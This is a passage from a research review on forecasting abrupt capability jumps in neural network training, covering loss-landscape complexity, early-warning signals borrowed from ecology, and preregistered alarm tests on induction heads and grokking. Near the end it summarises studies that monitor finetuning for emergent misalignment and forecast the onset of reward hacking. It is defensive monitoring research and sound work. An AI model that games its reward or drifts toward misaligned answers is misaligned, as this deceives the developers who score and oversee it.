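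For a network that groks at step 10,000, this gives a lead of about 7,800 steps. For one that groks after about step 39,000, it gives a lead longer than the run up to that point, so it can't be right for slow runs. A developer would also need to know the grokking step to use it. Only two of the 29 runs failed to grok, which is too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

### Estimates on larger models

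Researchers have since estimated the LLC in much larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did so for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and checked the estimates against a different kind of measurement. If a model has a low LLC, its weights have more room to move, so a developer should be able to store them less precisely. In theory, the number of bits needed per weight is approximately

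bits = (LLC ÷ number of weights) × log₂(1 ÷ permitted rise in loss)

Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct weight values left at that point rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with a fit of 0.98 out of 1. The estimates therefore reflect something real about models of this size, though Urdshals and colleagues caution that the results depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values. The LLC also rose during training, so an increase alone can't warn a developer of a capability jump.

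Others have applied the LLC to a 9-billion-weight reward model (a model that scores another model's answers). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the LLC to a small agent trained by RL.

Ji and colleagues identified which 26 of the 144 components in their Pythia model help it to close brackets correctly, then measured the curvature of the loss landscape around every component at all 154 checkpoints. When a component became more or less important to the predictions, the curvature around it tended to change between the same two checkpoints, with a median correlation of 0.51. They did not test whether the curvature changed earlier.

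Most of this match reflected a trend across the whole model. A component's curvature matched the importance of the typical component almost as well (0.50) as it matched that component's own importance, so a developer could learn little from curvature about which circuit was changing. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the components' LLC estimates and their importance was also much weaker for brackets in natural text (0.16) than for artificial strings of brackets (0.64).

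## Do fluctuations grow before a jump?

Estimating the shape of the loss landscape takes a lot of extra computation at every checkpoint, but there may be a way to detect changes in it with less computation. Each batch is a different sample of the data, so training constantly disturbs the weights, and the effect of a disturbance depends on the landscape around the model. Climate scientists and ecologists use the same idea to look for tipping points, where a small further change makes a system shift abruptly to a new state, as when a clear lake turns murky.

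### A well that flattens

Imagine a ball in a well whose height is ½kx², where x is the distance from the bottom and k is the curvature. If the ball moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, then

dx/dt = −kx, so x(t) = x(0) × e^(−kt)

The ball loses about 63 per cent of its displacement in a time of 1/k, called the relaxation time. If random pushes of strength σ keep disturbing the ball, the variance of its position settles at σ²/(2k). As the curvature approaches zero, the relaxation time and the variance both grow without limit. The table shows this for σ = 1.

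| Curvature | Relaxation time | Variance | Correlation between positions one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

Researchers call this critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea from the physics of magnets to ecology. Ecologists usually can't disturb a lake and time its recovery, so they track the variance and correlation of past measurements in a moving window. They can do this without knowing the mechanism behind the coming change, which would be a great advantage with a language model.

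### A jump between two wells

A system can also jump while its well is still intact. Suppose the height of the landscape is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx. When h is zero, the landscape has two equally deep wells, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a barrier between them. The ball starts in the left well, and raising h tilts the landscape to the right.

| Tilt (h) | Curvature of the left well | Relaxation time | Height of the barrier |
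|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.0003 |

Without random pushes, the ball stays on the left until that well disappears, at a tilt of about 0.385. The relaxation time grows without limit as the tilt approaches that value, so even an abrupt jump that is hard to reverse can give a warning. Random pushes can make the ball cross much earlier. At a tilt of 0.3, the barrier is a tenth of its original height, but the relaxation time has only a little more than doubled. The ball can even cross while the tilt stays fixed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that a system can jump without slowing down if outside conditions change too fast for it to keep up.

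### Which kind of jump happens in training?

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that grokking can be a jump over a barrier. They trained small linear networks with 170 weights to learn two features of artificial data. A network with a random start learned both in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). A network that started with only one feature learned stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other.

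The average waiting time τ followed a law that chemists use for reactions:

ln τ = constant + (barrier height ÷ noise level)

The noise level is proportional to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) divided by the batch size. If the barrier is five times the noise level, halving the learning rate makes it ten times the noise level, and the wait becomes e⁵, or about 148, times longer. In this kind of escape, the chance of jumping stays roughly constant over time. A network that has spent 5,000 epochs in its well is no closer to the jump than one that has spent 50, so no measurement of the well could show the jump getting nearer.

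However, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put their networks into the trap, which ordinary training may not do. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) also compares grokking to a discontinuous transition, but Ersoy and Wiesner cite another group that found no such barrier. Nanda and colleagues' network spent about 8,000 steps building its circuit before it grokked, which looks more like steady progress than an escape triggered by a chance fluctuation. Different tasks may well produce different kinds of jump.

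The simple theory also assumes that the system rests at the bottom of a well while something outside it slowly changes, but a model in training is still moving downhill. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) reports that relaxation times grew near a critical point in small networks, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers approached that point by changing the training objective (the quantity that training minimises), whereas a developer usually keeps the objective fixed and lets the run continue.

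### Losses that move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer developed a method for training runs in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). They reason that a new ability affects many examples at once. Before the ability works, the training procedure must already have started to move the weights in a direction that affects those examples together. Their losses should therefore begin to rise and fall in step, perhaps before the average loss has noticeably improved. The method works like this:

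1. Choose a fixed set of examples, called the probe set.
2. Record the model's loss on each example at regular intervals, and keep the most recent readings as a moving window.
3. For every pair of examples, calculate the covariance of their losses over the window. It is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.
4. Put the covariances in a matrix and calculate its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much the losses fluctuate in one particular joint pattern.

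Hennick and Corlouer then track two numbers. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns share the fluctuation:

participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of their squares)

| Eigenvalues for four examples | Total fluctuation | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
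| 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.43 | 1.2 |

In the first row, the four losses fluctuate independently. In the second, nearly all of the fluctuation is in one shared pattern. The total variance is the same in both rows, so a developer who tracked only that would miss the change. Hennick and Corlouer treat a rise in the heat capacity as the warning, and use the participation ratio to judge whether the change involves one direction or many.

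They tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations. They already knew where each transition was and checked when the heat capacity rose relative to it. The method gave an early signal in all four settings without being adjusted for each one. That is a good range for a method that needs no knowledge of the mechanism. But Howe, who had a different label-free spectral signal fail a preregistered test, points out that they give no lead times at a controlled false-alarm rate.

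Ordinary progress can also look like coordination. Suppose the losses on four examples all fall steadily from 3 nats to 2 within one window. They move together perfectly, so the matrix has one eigenvalue of about 0.33 and three of zero, and the participation ratio is 1. A jump already under way would give the same result. Subtracting the trend within each window, as ecologists usually do, would reduce this problem. The heat capacity is also sensitive to the overall noise level. Doubling every fluctuation makes the eigenvalues 4 times as large and their variance 16 times as large, but doesn't change the participation ratio.

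The method takes little compute, because it only requires running the model on the probe set and doing some matrix arithmetic. But if none of the examples in the probe set depends on a new skill, their losses won't show that the model is acquiring it. Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge this limitation. In small experiments, a random sample of the data covers most of what the network can learn, but a large model can learn far more than any modest sample covers. A developer who wants to detect growing skill at breaking into computers must therefore include examples that require it, as with the watch lists of losses on chosen texts.

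Other signals based on a spectrum behave differently. In Xu's grokking runs, the measure of curvature peaked before the network grokked, while the gap between the two largest values in a spectrum kept widening long afterwards. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes a signal that rises around the transition in modular addition. This signal may help locate the jump without giving much warning of it.

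Fluctuations can also peak because the jump is already happening. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that, during reinforcement learning, the length of a language model's solutions varies most when its accuracy on a problem jumps. Suppose the model's old solutions take ten steps and its new ones take four. If a share p of its attempts use the new method, the variance in length is 36 × p × (1 − p). This is 3.2 when a tenth of attempts use the new method and peaks at 9 when half do. By the time a developer could recognise the peak, the model would already be using the new method half the time.

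### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a sign much earlier in training in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one run that grokked, the network memorised its training examples within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to solve new ones.

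For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps by removing the slow trend and calculating the variance of what remained. The combinations with strong early oscillations largely matched those where the network had learned to solve new examples by step 10,000. For the run that grokked at about step 7,000, a sign at step 400 would come about 6,600 steps earlier.

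The method helps researchers decide which of many small runs to continue, as intended. It is less useful for forecasting a jump within one run, because it compares different settings and predicts whether a network will grok but not when. Notsawo and colleagues judged the match by comparing two maps of the settings and give no false-alarm rate for that comparison. They also found that a high learning rate can increase oscillations without causing grokking.

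The oscillations may not be critical slowing down at all. One explanation Notsawo and colleagues consider is that the network is in a narrow valley, where it bounces between steep walls while it makes slow progress along the floor. Simple gradient descent shows why that matters. With learning rate η and curvature k, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk. If random pushes add a variance of 1 at each step, the results are:

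| ηk | Variance | Correlation between successive positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (flat) | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9 (steep) | 5.3 | −0.9 |

Fluctuations grow when the landscape becomes either very flat or very steep, so a developer who sees only that the variance has risen can't tell which happened. The correlation distinguishes the two cases in this simple example, but a real model has flat and steep directions at the same time.

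### A signal eight epochs early

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal based on a bifurcation, a point where a system's stable states change in number or kind. Yang attaches a small clustering model to a network's internal activity. It learns alongside the network without influencing it, and tries to describe the activity as a set of round clusters of equal width. If the clusters are wide compared with the activity's spread, their centres all settle in the same place. Once they are narrow enough, that arrangement becomes unstable and the centres move apart. This happens when

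β > β_c = 1 ÷ (largest variance of the activity in any direction)

where β is one divided by the variance of a cluster. If the activity's largest variance is 4, for example, the centres separate when the cluster variance falls below 4. Yang tracks the ratio β/β_c, which requires no labelled data.

In one experiment, Yang trained an image network for 50 epochs, once normally and four times with a deliberate change to the procedure. When Yang removed a step that keeps the network's outputs distinct, the ratio diverged from that of the normal run at epoch 2. The network's accuracy at grouping images diverged about eight epochs later, at epoch 10. By the end, accuracy was about 25 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the normal run.

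Yang ran only one seed for each condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Without several normal runs to compare, nobody can tell how often the ratio would differ that much by chance. Using a much smaller batch size also moved the ratio at epoch 2, but that network ended with a higher accuracy of about 70 per cent, so the early signal didn't show whether the network would get better or worse.

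Yang's grokking experiments, which used three seeds per condition, are more informative. In the standard set-up, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network grokked at about step 8,900. Yang interprets the crossing as when the network becomes able to grok. But the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs of the main comparison, including three without weight decay that hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps. Those three runs ended with a higher ratio than the runs that grokked. They might have grokked with more training, since networks with weak weight decay took about 147,000 steps, but a high ratio still doesn't mean that the jump is near.

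Weight decay predicted the timing much better. The number of steps to grokking was proportional to (weight decay)^−1.23, so halving the weight decay multiplied the number of steps by about 2.3. The developer sets the weight decay before the run starts, so this forecast hardly depends on the ratio.

Yang's best evidence that early changes predict later ones comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into separate features. After 5 per cent of the autoencoder's training, Yang ranked its features by how consistently they responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. By the end of training, the features that had ranked in the top tenth scored 0.82 on that measure, and those in the bottom tenth scored 0.47. The result held across three seeds. But the language model was already trained and didn't change, so the result shows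 that the autoencoder's features settle early, not that the model's abilities do.

### The record in other sciences

Ecologists and climate scientists have used these signals for longer, and they disagree about how far to trust them. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) used a simple model to simulate an Atlantic ocean current. The current reached a tipping point when feedback was strong but changed smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance and correlation rose significantly in both cases. An AI developer could likewise see fluctuations grow before a gradual improvement and wrongly expect a jump.

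Rietkerk and colleagues also show that changes in how people collect data can create a false signal. Training runs have a similar problem. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during a run, which shrinks the fluctuations and could hide a real rise in variance.

Sometimes the warning signal comes late or falls when it should rise. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several dimensions, the usual warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated networks of connected elements and measured the variance between elements at a single moment. In some simulations, this variance fell as the tipping point approached, because weaker connections made the elements more alike. Comparing each element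 with its own earlier value largely fixed the problem. Since some training examples are always harder than others, a developer who compares losses across examples could likewise compare each example's loss with its own earlier value.

Even a correct signal may not identify what is coming. Lohmann (2026) explains in *Predicting tipping points* that a system with several alternative states can slow down in the same way whichever one it is about to enter. Predicting which one requires detailed knowledge of the system, and these signals were appealing because they didn't require that knowledge.

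In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signals could tell real collapses of honeybee hives from false alarms. They compared five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated hives that survived. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, where guessing scores 0.5.

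| Measure | Daily temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. Average temperature was a slightly better signal, though ten hives are too few for a precise estimate. In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a beekeeper can wait. In Billa's experiments, the log-probability of the correct answer was also a simple and useful measure. A developer who can measure the relevant ability directly, even crudely, should probably start with that measurement.

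Lohmann notes that climate scientists can't check their methods on earlier examples of the events they fear. AI researchers have an advantage here because they can repeat small training runs, as Howe did, and count how often a signal is right. But *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can choose measurements and thresholds that fit past tipping points and still fail on future ones, so AI researchers would have to settle on both before the test runs begin.

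## How do warning signals score as forecasts?

In July 2026, Howe published the most thorough test so far of warning signals with thresholds set before the test runs began. It covers the emergence of induction in very small language models and the timing of grokking in several hundred other networks.

### One alarm per run

Howe gives each alarm rule only the part of a run's log that exists at the current step. Each rule is allowed a single alarm, because a rule that could go off repeatedly would eventually be right. An alarm that goes off after the ability has arrived scores a lead of zero.

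Howe chooses thresholds on one group of runs, allowing at most 5 per cent false alarms, and scores them on another. Each group must include at least five runs where the ability never appears because, as an earlier attempt showed, with only one such run the measured false-alarm rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

In the language-model experiments, the false-alarm rate comes from blocked runs, which Howe set up so that the ability couldn't form. Before each set of test runs, Howe recorded the rule and the pass mark in a public code repository. The time stamps show that the rule came before the data, though the repository was the study's own and not an outside registry.

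### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Each token depends on the one before it, but stretches of text also repeat at varying distances, so a model can predict better by continuing the repetition, which is called induction. Thirty models had two layers and differed only in their random seeds. Ten more trained on the same language without repetition, and the last five had a single layer, which is too few for induction.

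The alarm is based on the previous-token head, which induction heads rely on. It goes off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reaches 0.10. This score measures how much the head attends to the token just before the current one.

Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came first in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the steps it took induction to appear. Runs with earlier alarms almost always developed induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

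An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well (also 0.977) when Howe gave it the best threshold in hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the signals on rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good, but now reports lead as well. The slight improvement in copying before the main jump was almost uncorrelated with when the jump arrived (−0.03).

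To add a margin of error, Howe used half of the seeds to measure how far arrivals strayed from 975 steps after the alarm. A margin of 150 steps either way met the 90 per cent target and covered all 15 of the remaining runs. Someone who knew only the earlier arrival dates would have needed a window of 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrows the window to about a sixth. The formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses only the batch size and sequence length, so it gives all 30 runs the same date. However, the arrival dates varied little. The latest arrival came at 1.31 times the step of the earliest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set for a useful test.

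None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the runs without repetition too, but its score there never rose above 0.061. These runs were an easy test because looking one token back in such a simple language helps only to continue a repetition, so the head that triggers the alarm had no use.

### New configurations, and a language built to fool the alarm

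Howe then applied the rule unchanged to new kinds of run, forecasting an arrival 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| What changed | Arrivals inside the forecast window | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

These are good results for a rule with no adjustable parts left. Howe had thought the fixed delay was the part most likely to fail, because thresholds fitted to one type of task in the grokking experiments had not carried over to another.

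Howe next tried to make the alarm fail by designing a language in which the next token depends on both the current token and the previous one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A combined rule fixed this problem by requiring both a high previous-token score and the first signs of copying in the model's predictions at the same evaluation. Howe had written this rule down in advance. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, put all ten successful runs in the right order, and had a median lead of 1,900 steps. Copying alone would not have been reliable, since it briefly set off false alarms in two runs out of ten.

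Ordinary text is probably more like the trap language than the first language. Knowing the word before "of", for example, helps a model predict the word after it, so previous-token heads are useful even without induction. A developer would therefore need the combined alarm. But in the trap language the head forms early whether or not induction follows, so the timing of the combined alarm probably depends mostly on the copying. If so, the alarm goes off when the ability has already begun to show faintly, and it improves on careful testing less than the first experiment suggests.

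The true false-alarm rate could also be well above the observed zero. If it were 26 per cent, ten blocked runs would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The same calculation for all 33 blocked runs in the language-model experiments gives an upper limit of about 9 per cent, but most of those runs were the easy kind.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The fixed delay held under two changes of configuration because neither changed the pace of learning much. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the capability's arrival became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In either case, a gap of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, far outside the forecast window.

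What stayed roughly constant was the proportion. Across 80 runs, in which arrival times varied threefold, the alarm typically came 84.3 per cent of the way to the arrival. Dividing by 0.843 gives the rule

arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

If the alarm goes off at step 10,000, the ability should arrive at about step 11,900. In the 80 runs, the ability arrived at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, which gives a window from step 11,100 to step 13,600.

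Howe found this pattern in finished runs, so it had to be tested on new ones. Howe fixed the window before training five new models at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five arrivals fell inside the window, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and the new blocked runs gave no false alarms.

The proportional rule works across a wider range of runs than the fixed delay, but its forecasts are less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, which is typical of the first 30 runs, its window is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed delay. The arrivals in those runs were spread over only 1,750 steps, so a developer repeating a familiar configuration would learn little more from the proportional rule than from the arrivals in earlier runs. The rule is more useful for a new configuration, which has no earlier runs to compare with.

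Nobody knows why the figure is about 0.84, though Howe hypothesizes that different skills compete to shape the weights. The proportion isn't universal. In Xu's grokking experiments, the curvature measure's lead grows as the grokking step raised to a power between 1.13 and 1.27, depending on the task. If a run takes ten times as long, Howe's rule gives ten times the notice, while Xu's curves give between 13 and 19 times.

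### The same precursor in public models

Howe looked for the same sequence in public models with up to about a billion weights. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37 at step 512, while copying was still close to zero. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the models predicted repeated text better than fresh text by 9.7 nats per token. The previous-token alarm came at least one checkpoint before the ability in every set, and before the best possible loss alarm in four of the five. The loss alarm did better here than in the small runs, giving about one checkpoint of real notice.

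Two generations of OLMo, an open family with different data and a different design, showed the same order:

| Model | Previous-token score | Copying advantage at that point | Ability present by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats (below the 2-nat standard) | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | none | 21 billion tokens |

These results are useful partly because *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* excluded OLMo on the assumption that its first public checkpoint probably came after induction had formed. They don't test the proportional rule, though, because the ability could have arrived in OLMo 2 at any point between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

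*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) adds some causal evidence from three finished models with about a billion active weights each. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each model cut accuracy on an induction test to zero in two of them and to 0.3 per cent in the third. But the models had got only 1 to 5 per cent right before the removal, and in the third model, removing random heads from the same layers also cut accuracy, from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent.

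Whether the precursor comes first depends on the threshold a researcher sets for it. Xu required 30 heads in a model to attend strongly to the previous token. The one-billion-parameter version of OLMo reached that threshold at 117 billion tokens, long after its first three induction heads, which Xu dated to 23 billion, so an alarm set at 30 heads would have gone off far too late. Howe required only one head, which is all the mechanism needs.

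Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a warning seem earlier than it was. Xu reports that the output of one Pythia head began to vary in many more directions at 0.54 billion tokens, but that the head passed the test for induction only at 6.3 billion, about twelve times as many tokens. Xu took no readings of that head between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, so it may have passed earlier. In a separate measurement, Xu found a strong induction head in the model at 2.1 billion tokens, so the model's first induction head appeared at no more than about four times the token count of the warning.

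*PolyPythias* added runs with other seeds, which weakens Howe's argument that public models can't test forecasts for individual runs because there is only one run of each configuration. The harder problem is that *PolyPythias* has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. If the step at which runs gain an ability varied by a factor of 1.31, as in Howe's small runs, it might range from 760 to 1,000, and every run would seem to gain the ability at the same checkpoint.

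*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked the precursor, previous-token heads, across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, slightly earlier in larger models. Seeds of the same size followed nearly identical curves, with an average correlation of 0.99, although the heads' positions in the network varied. This consistency is encouraging for finding the precursor in a new model, but it leaves no visible differences in timing between seeds of the same size for a forecast to explain.

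A correct forecast that an ability will appear can still mislead someone about the finished model, because the ability can fade later. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. The smaller *PolyPythias* models also lost accuracy on standard tests between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar tracked eight structural abilities in a model with 11.5 million weights. Three peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in all five seeds.

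### Alarms that worked until the recipe changed

Howe's grokking experiments came first and produced most of the failures. They used 466 runs of small networks that learned modular arithmetic or recognised handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe changed the training procedure in ways that shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to 100.

Forecasting went well under a single procedure. A rule that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice on the digit task, which was 60 per cent of the delay before grokking, and it raised no false alarms in the blocked runs. On fresh runs it gave 18,000 steps of notice, and the pass mark was 5,200.

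Howe then fitted the rules on ordinary runs and applied them to runs with the altered procedures. An alarm based on the total size of the weights now had a median lead of zero, and the combined rule also failed. The combined rule's other readings had kept false alarms down by detecting the normal conditions for grokking, which the new procedures changed.

*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) suggests that a warning signal's usefulness can depend on the training procedure. In ordinary training on modular arithmetic, adding 10 to the overall size of the weights delayed grokking at least 31-fold. When the procedure also pushed the network to represent related inputs in similar ways, the same increase delayed grokking by a factor of only 1.22. An alarm triggered by shrinking weights therefore makes sense for ordinary training but is nearly useless for the modified procedure.

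A simpler signal, based only on the contents of the network's internal representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of notice after the change, but it was prone to false alarms. Howe kept the long notice and made the signal more reliable by accepting it only when the size of the weights was in a range where earlier work had shown grokking could happen. This gave 12,400 steps of notice and no misses. The limits of that range came from understanding the mechanism rather than from fitting past alarms, which is probably why they kept working.

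On the arithmetic runs, no warning rule kept its false alarm rate below 5 per cent. Some blocked networks had developed all the right internal structure but still couldn't generalise, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking.

The most striking failure was a spectral signal that needed no labels and no knowledge of the mechanism. It had a lead of 34,200 steps on the runs Howe first used to validate it, but in a confirmation test with fresh runs, it went off in blocked runs too. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the changes to the training procedure. Those changes also affected when grokking happened, so a signal that responded to them could look like a forecast.

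### What other scored alarms achieved

Howe writes that earlier work had never scored warnings in this way, but *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* had done some of it two months before. Its alarm follows the probabilities that a network gives to correct answers and goes off when a simple linear model can no longer reproduce how they change. On 17 fresh runs of modular addition, the results depended heavily on the threshold:

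| Threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the normal level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The middle row shows the rule chosen beforehand. Because there were so few runs, the uncertainty range for its lead is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a different group of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs.

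Blocked or failed runs also weaken the case for Xu's curvature measure, which rose before grokking in nearly every run. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), an earlier study of the measure, reports that it rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level in control runs that never generalised. Xu's alarm requires both a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute value, so those runs would have met at least the first condition.

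A signal that comes before every jump may still not help predict when the jump will happen. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how many of a network's units had settled on the same mathematical pattern. On multiplication tasks, this signal usually appeared before grokking. However, memorisation of the training examples preceded grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin. All runs of a given task memorised their examples at the same checkpoint, so memorisation couldn't show which run would grok sooner. The new signal was not much better, with a rank correlation of 0.18 between its timing and that of grokking. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version of the paper, which had called the signal the earliest available predictor of circuit formation.

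One monitor for larger models has had much lower error rates. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took finished models with 7 to 9 billion weights and trained them further on narrow datasets, several of which cause emergent misalignment. Every 10 steps, they measured how far a model's internal activity had moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and used this to predict the model's share of misaligned answers. On new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones.

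In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor went off before or at the checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6 per cent. Alarms at that checkpoint give no advance notice. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which takes few resources, to decide when to run more demanding tests. Its false-alarm rate is per checkpoint, so it isn't comparable with Howe's, which is per run. With 13 checkpoints per run and independent errors, a rate of 2 per cent per checkpoint would set off an alarm in 23 per cent of safe runs. Errors in the same run probably cluster, which would make the real figure lower.

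*SimHack* (2026) forecasts reward hacking, a problem developers already worry about, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Before the reinforcement learning run starts, it simulates how the model's behaviour would develop and predicts when detectable hacking will begin. The median error was 11.3 per cent, so if hacking began at step 1,000, a typical forecast would be off by about 113 steps. Across training recipes, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers needed data from 33 recipes and about 9,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so this forecast also relies on many earlier runs where the behaviour had appeared.

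### What a frontier developer would be missing

Howe's result concerns one ability, the one whose mechanism researchers understand best. For most abilities of concern, someone would have to discover the precursor by other means before Howe's method could score it.

The language-model study can be run on a single consumer graphics card, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have replicated it or published a direct criticism of it. A replication by another group, using a different ability, would be more informative than repeating the same experiment with more random seeds. It would show whether warning signals generally appear in the last sixth of the way to an ability or whether induction is a special case.

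Frontier developers have no blocked runs either, meaning runs where whatever teaches an ability is removed from the training data. Howe considers a collection of them the most useful thing a laboratory could take from the study, and argues that the method works in principle at any scale. Blocking induction meant generating text without repetition. To block skill at breaking into computers, a developer would have to decide which of the manuals, bug reports and ordinary code in the training data teach it, and a model trained without them might differ from the real one in many other ways.

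## What can be learned from testing saved checkpoints?

A frontier developer may have no blocked runs, but it has many checkpoints from the run in progress. A benchmark shows only what each checkpoint can already do. Researchers have looked for earlier signs of a capability jump in the model's internal activity, in what a checkpoint can do after a little extra training, and in questions that reveal how a model reaches its answers.

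### Information the model doesn't use yet

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity while leaving the model unchanged. At each position in a text, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It gives one answer if the total is above zero and another if below. If the probe works on new examples, the information it was trained to detect is present in the model's activity in a form that is easy to extract.

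The model can still get the answer wrong, because its output layer applies different weights to the same numbers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, study this with phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model must choose between "are" and "is". It prefers "are" when

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

Here w_are and w_is are the output layer's weights for the two words, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose h is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. A probe with weights (0, 1) is always right. If w_are − w_is is (0.5, 0), the total is 0.5 for both kinds of subject, so the model always chooses "are" and is right half the time. If training changes the difference to (0.5, 1), the totals become 1.5 and −0.5, and the model is always right, although h hasn't changed.

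In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, while the model's own choices were still at chance. Yao and colleagues found that a smaller Pythia model had learned this kind of agreement by step 2,000. If the larger model learned it no later, the probe gave at most about 1,500 steps of warning, or 1 per cent of the run.

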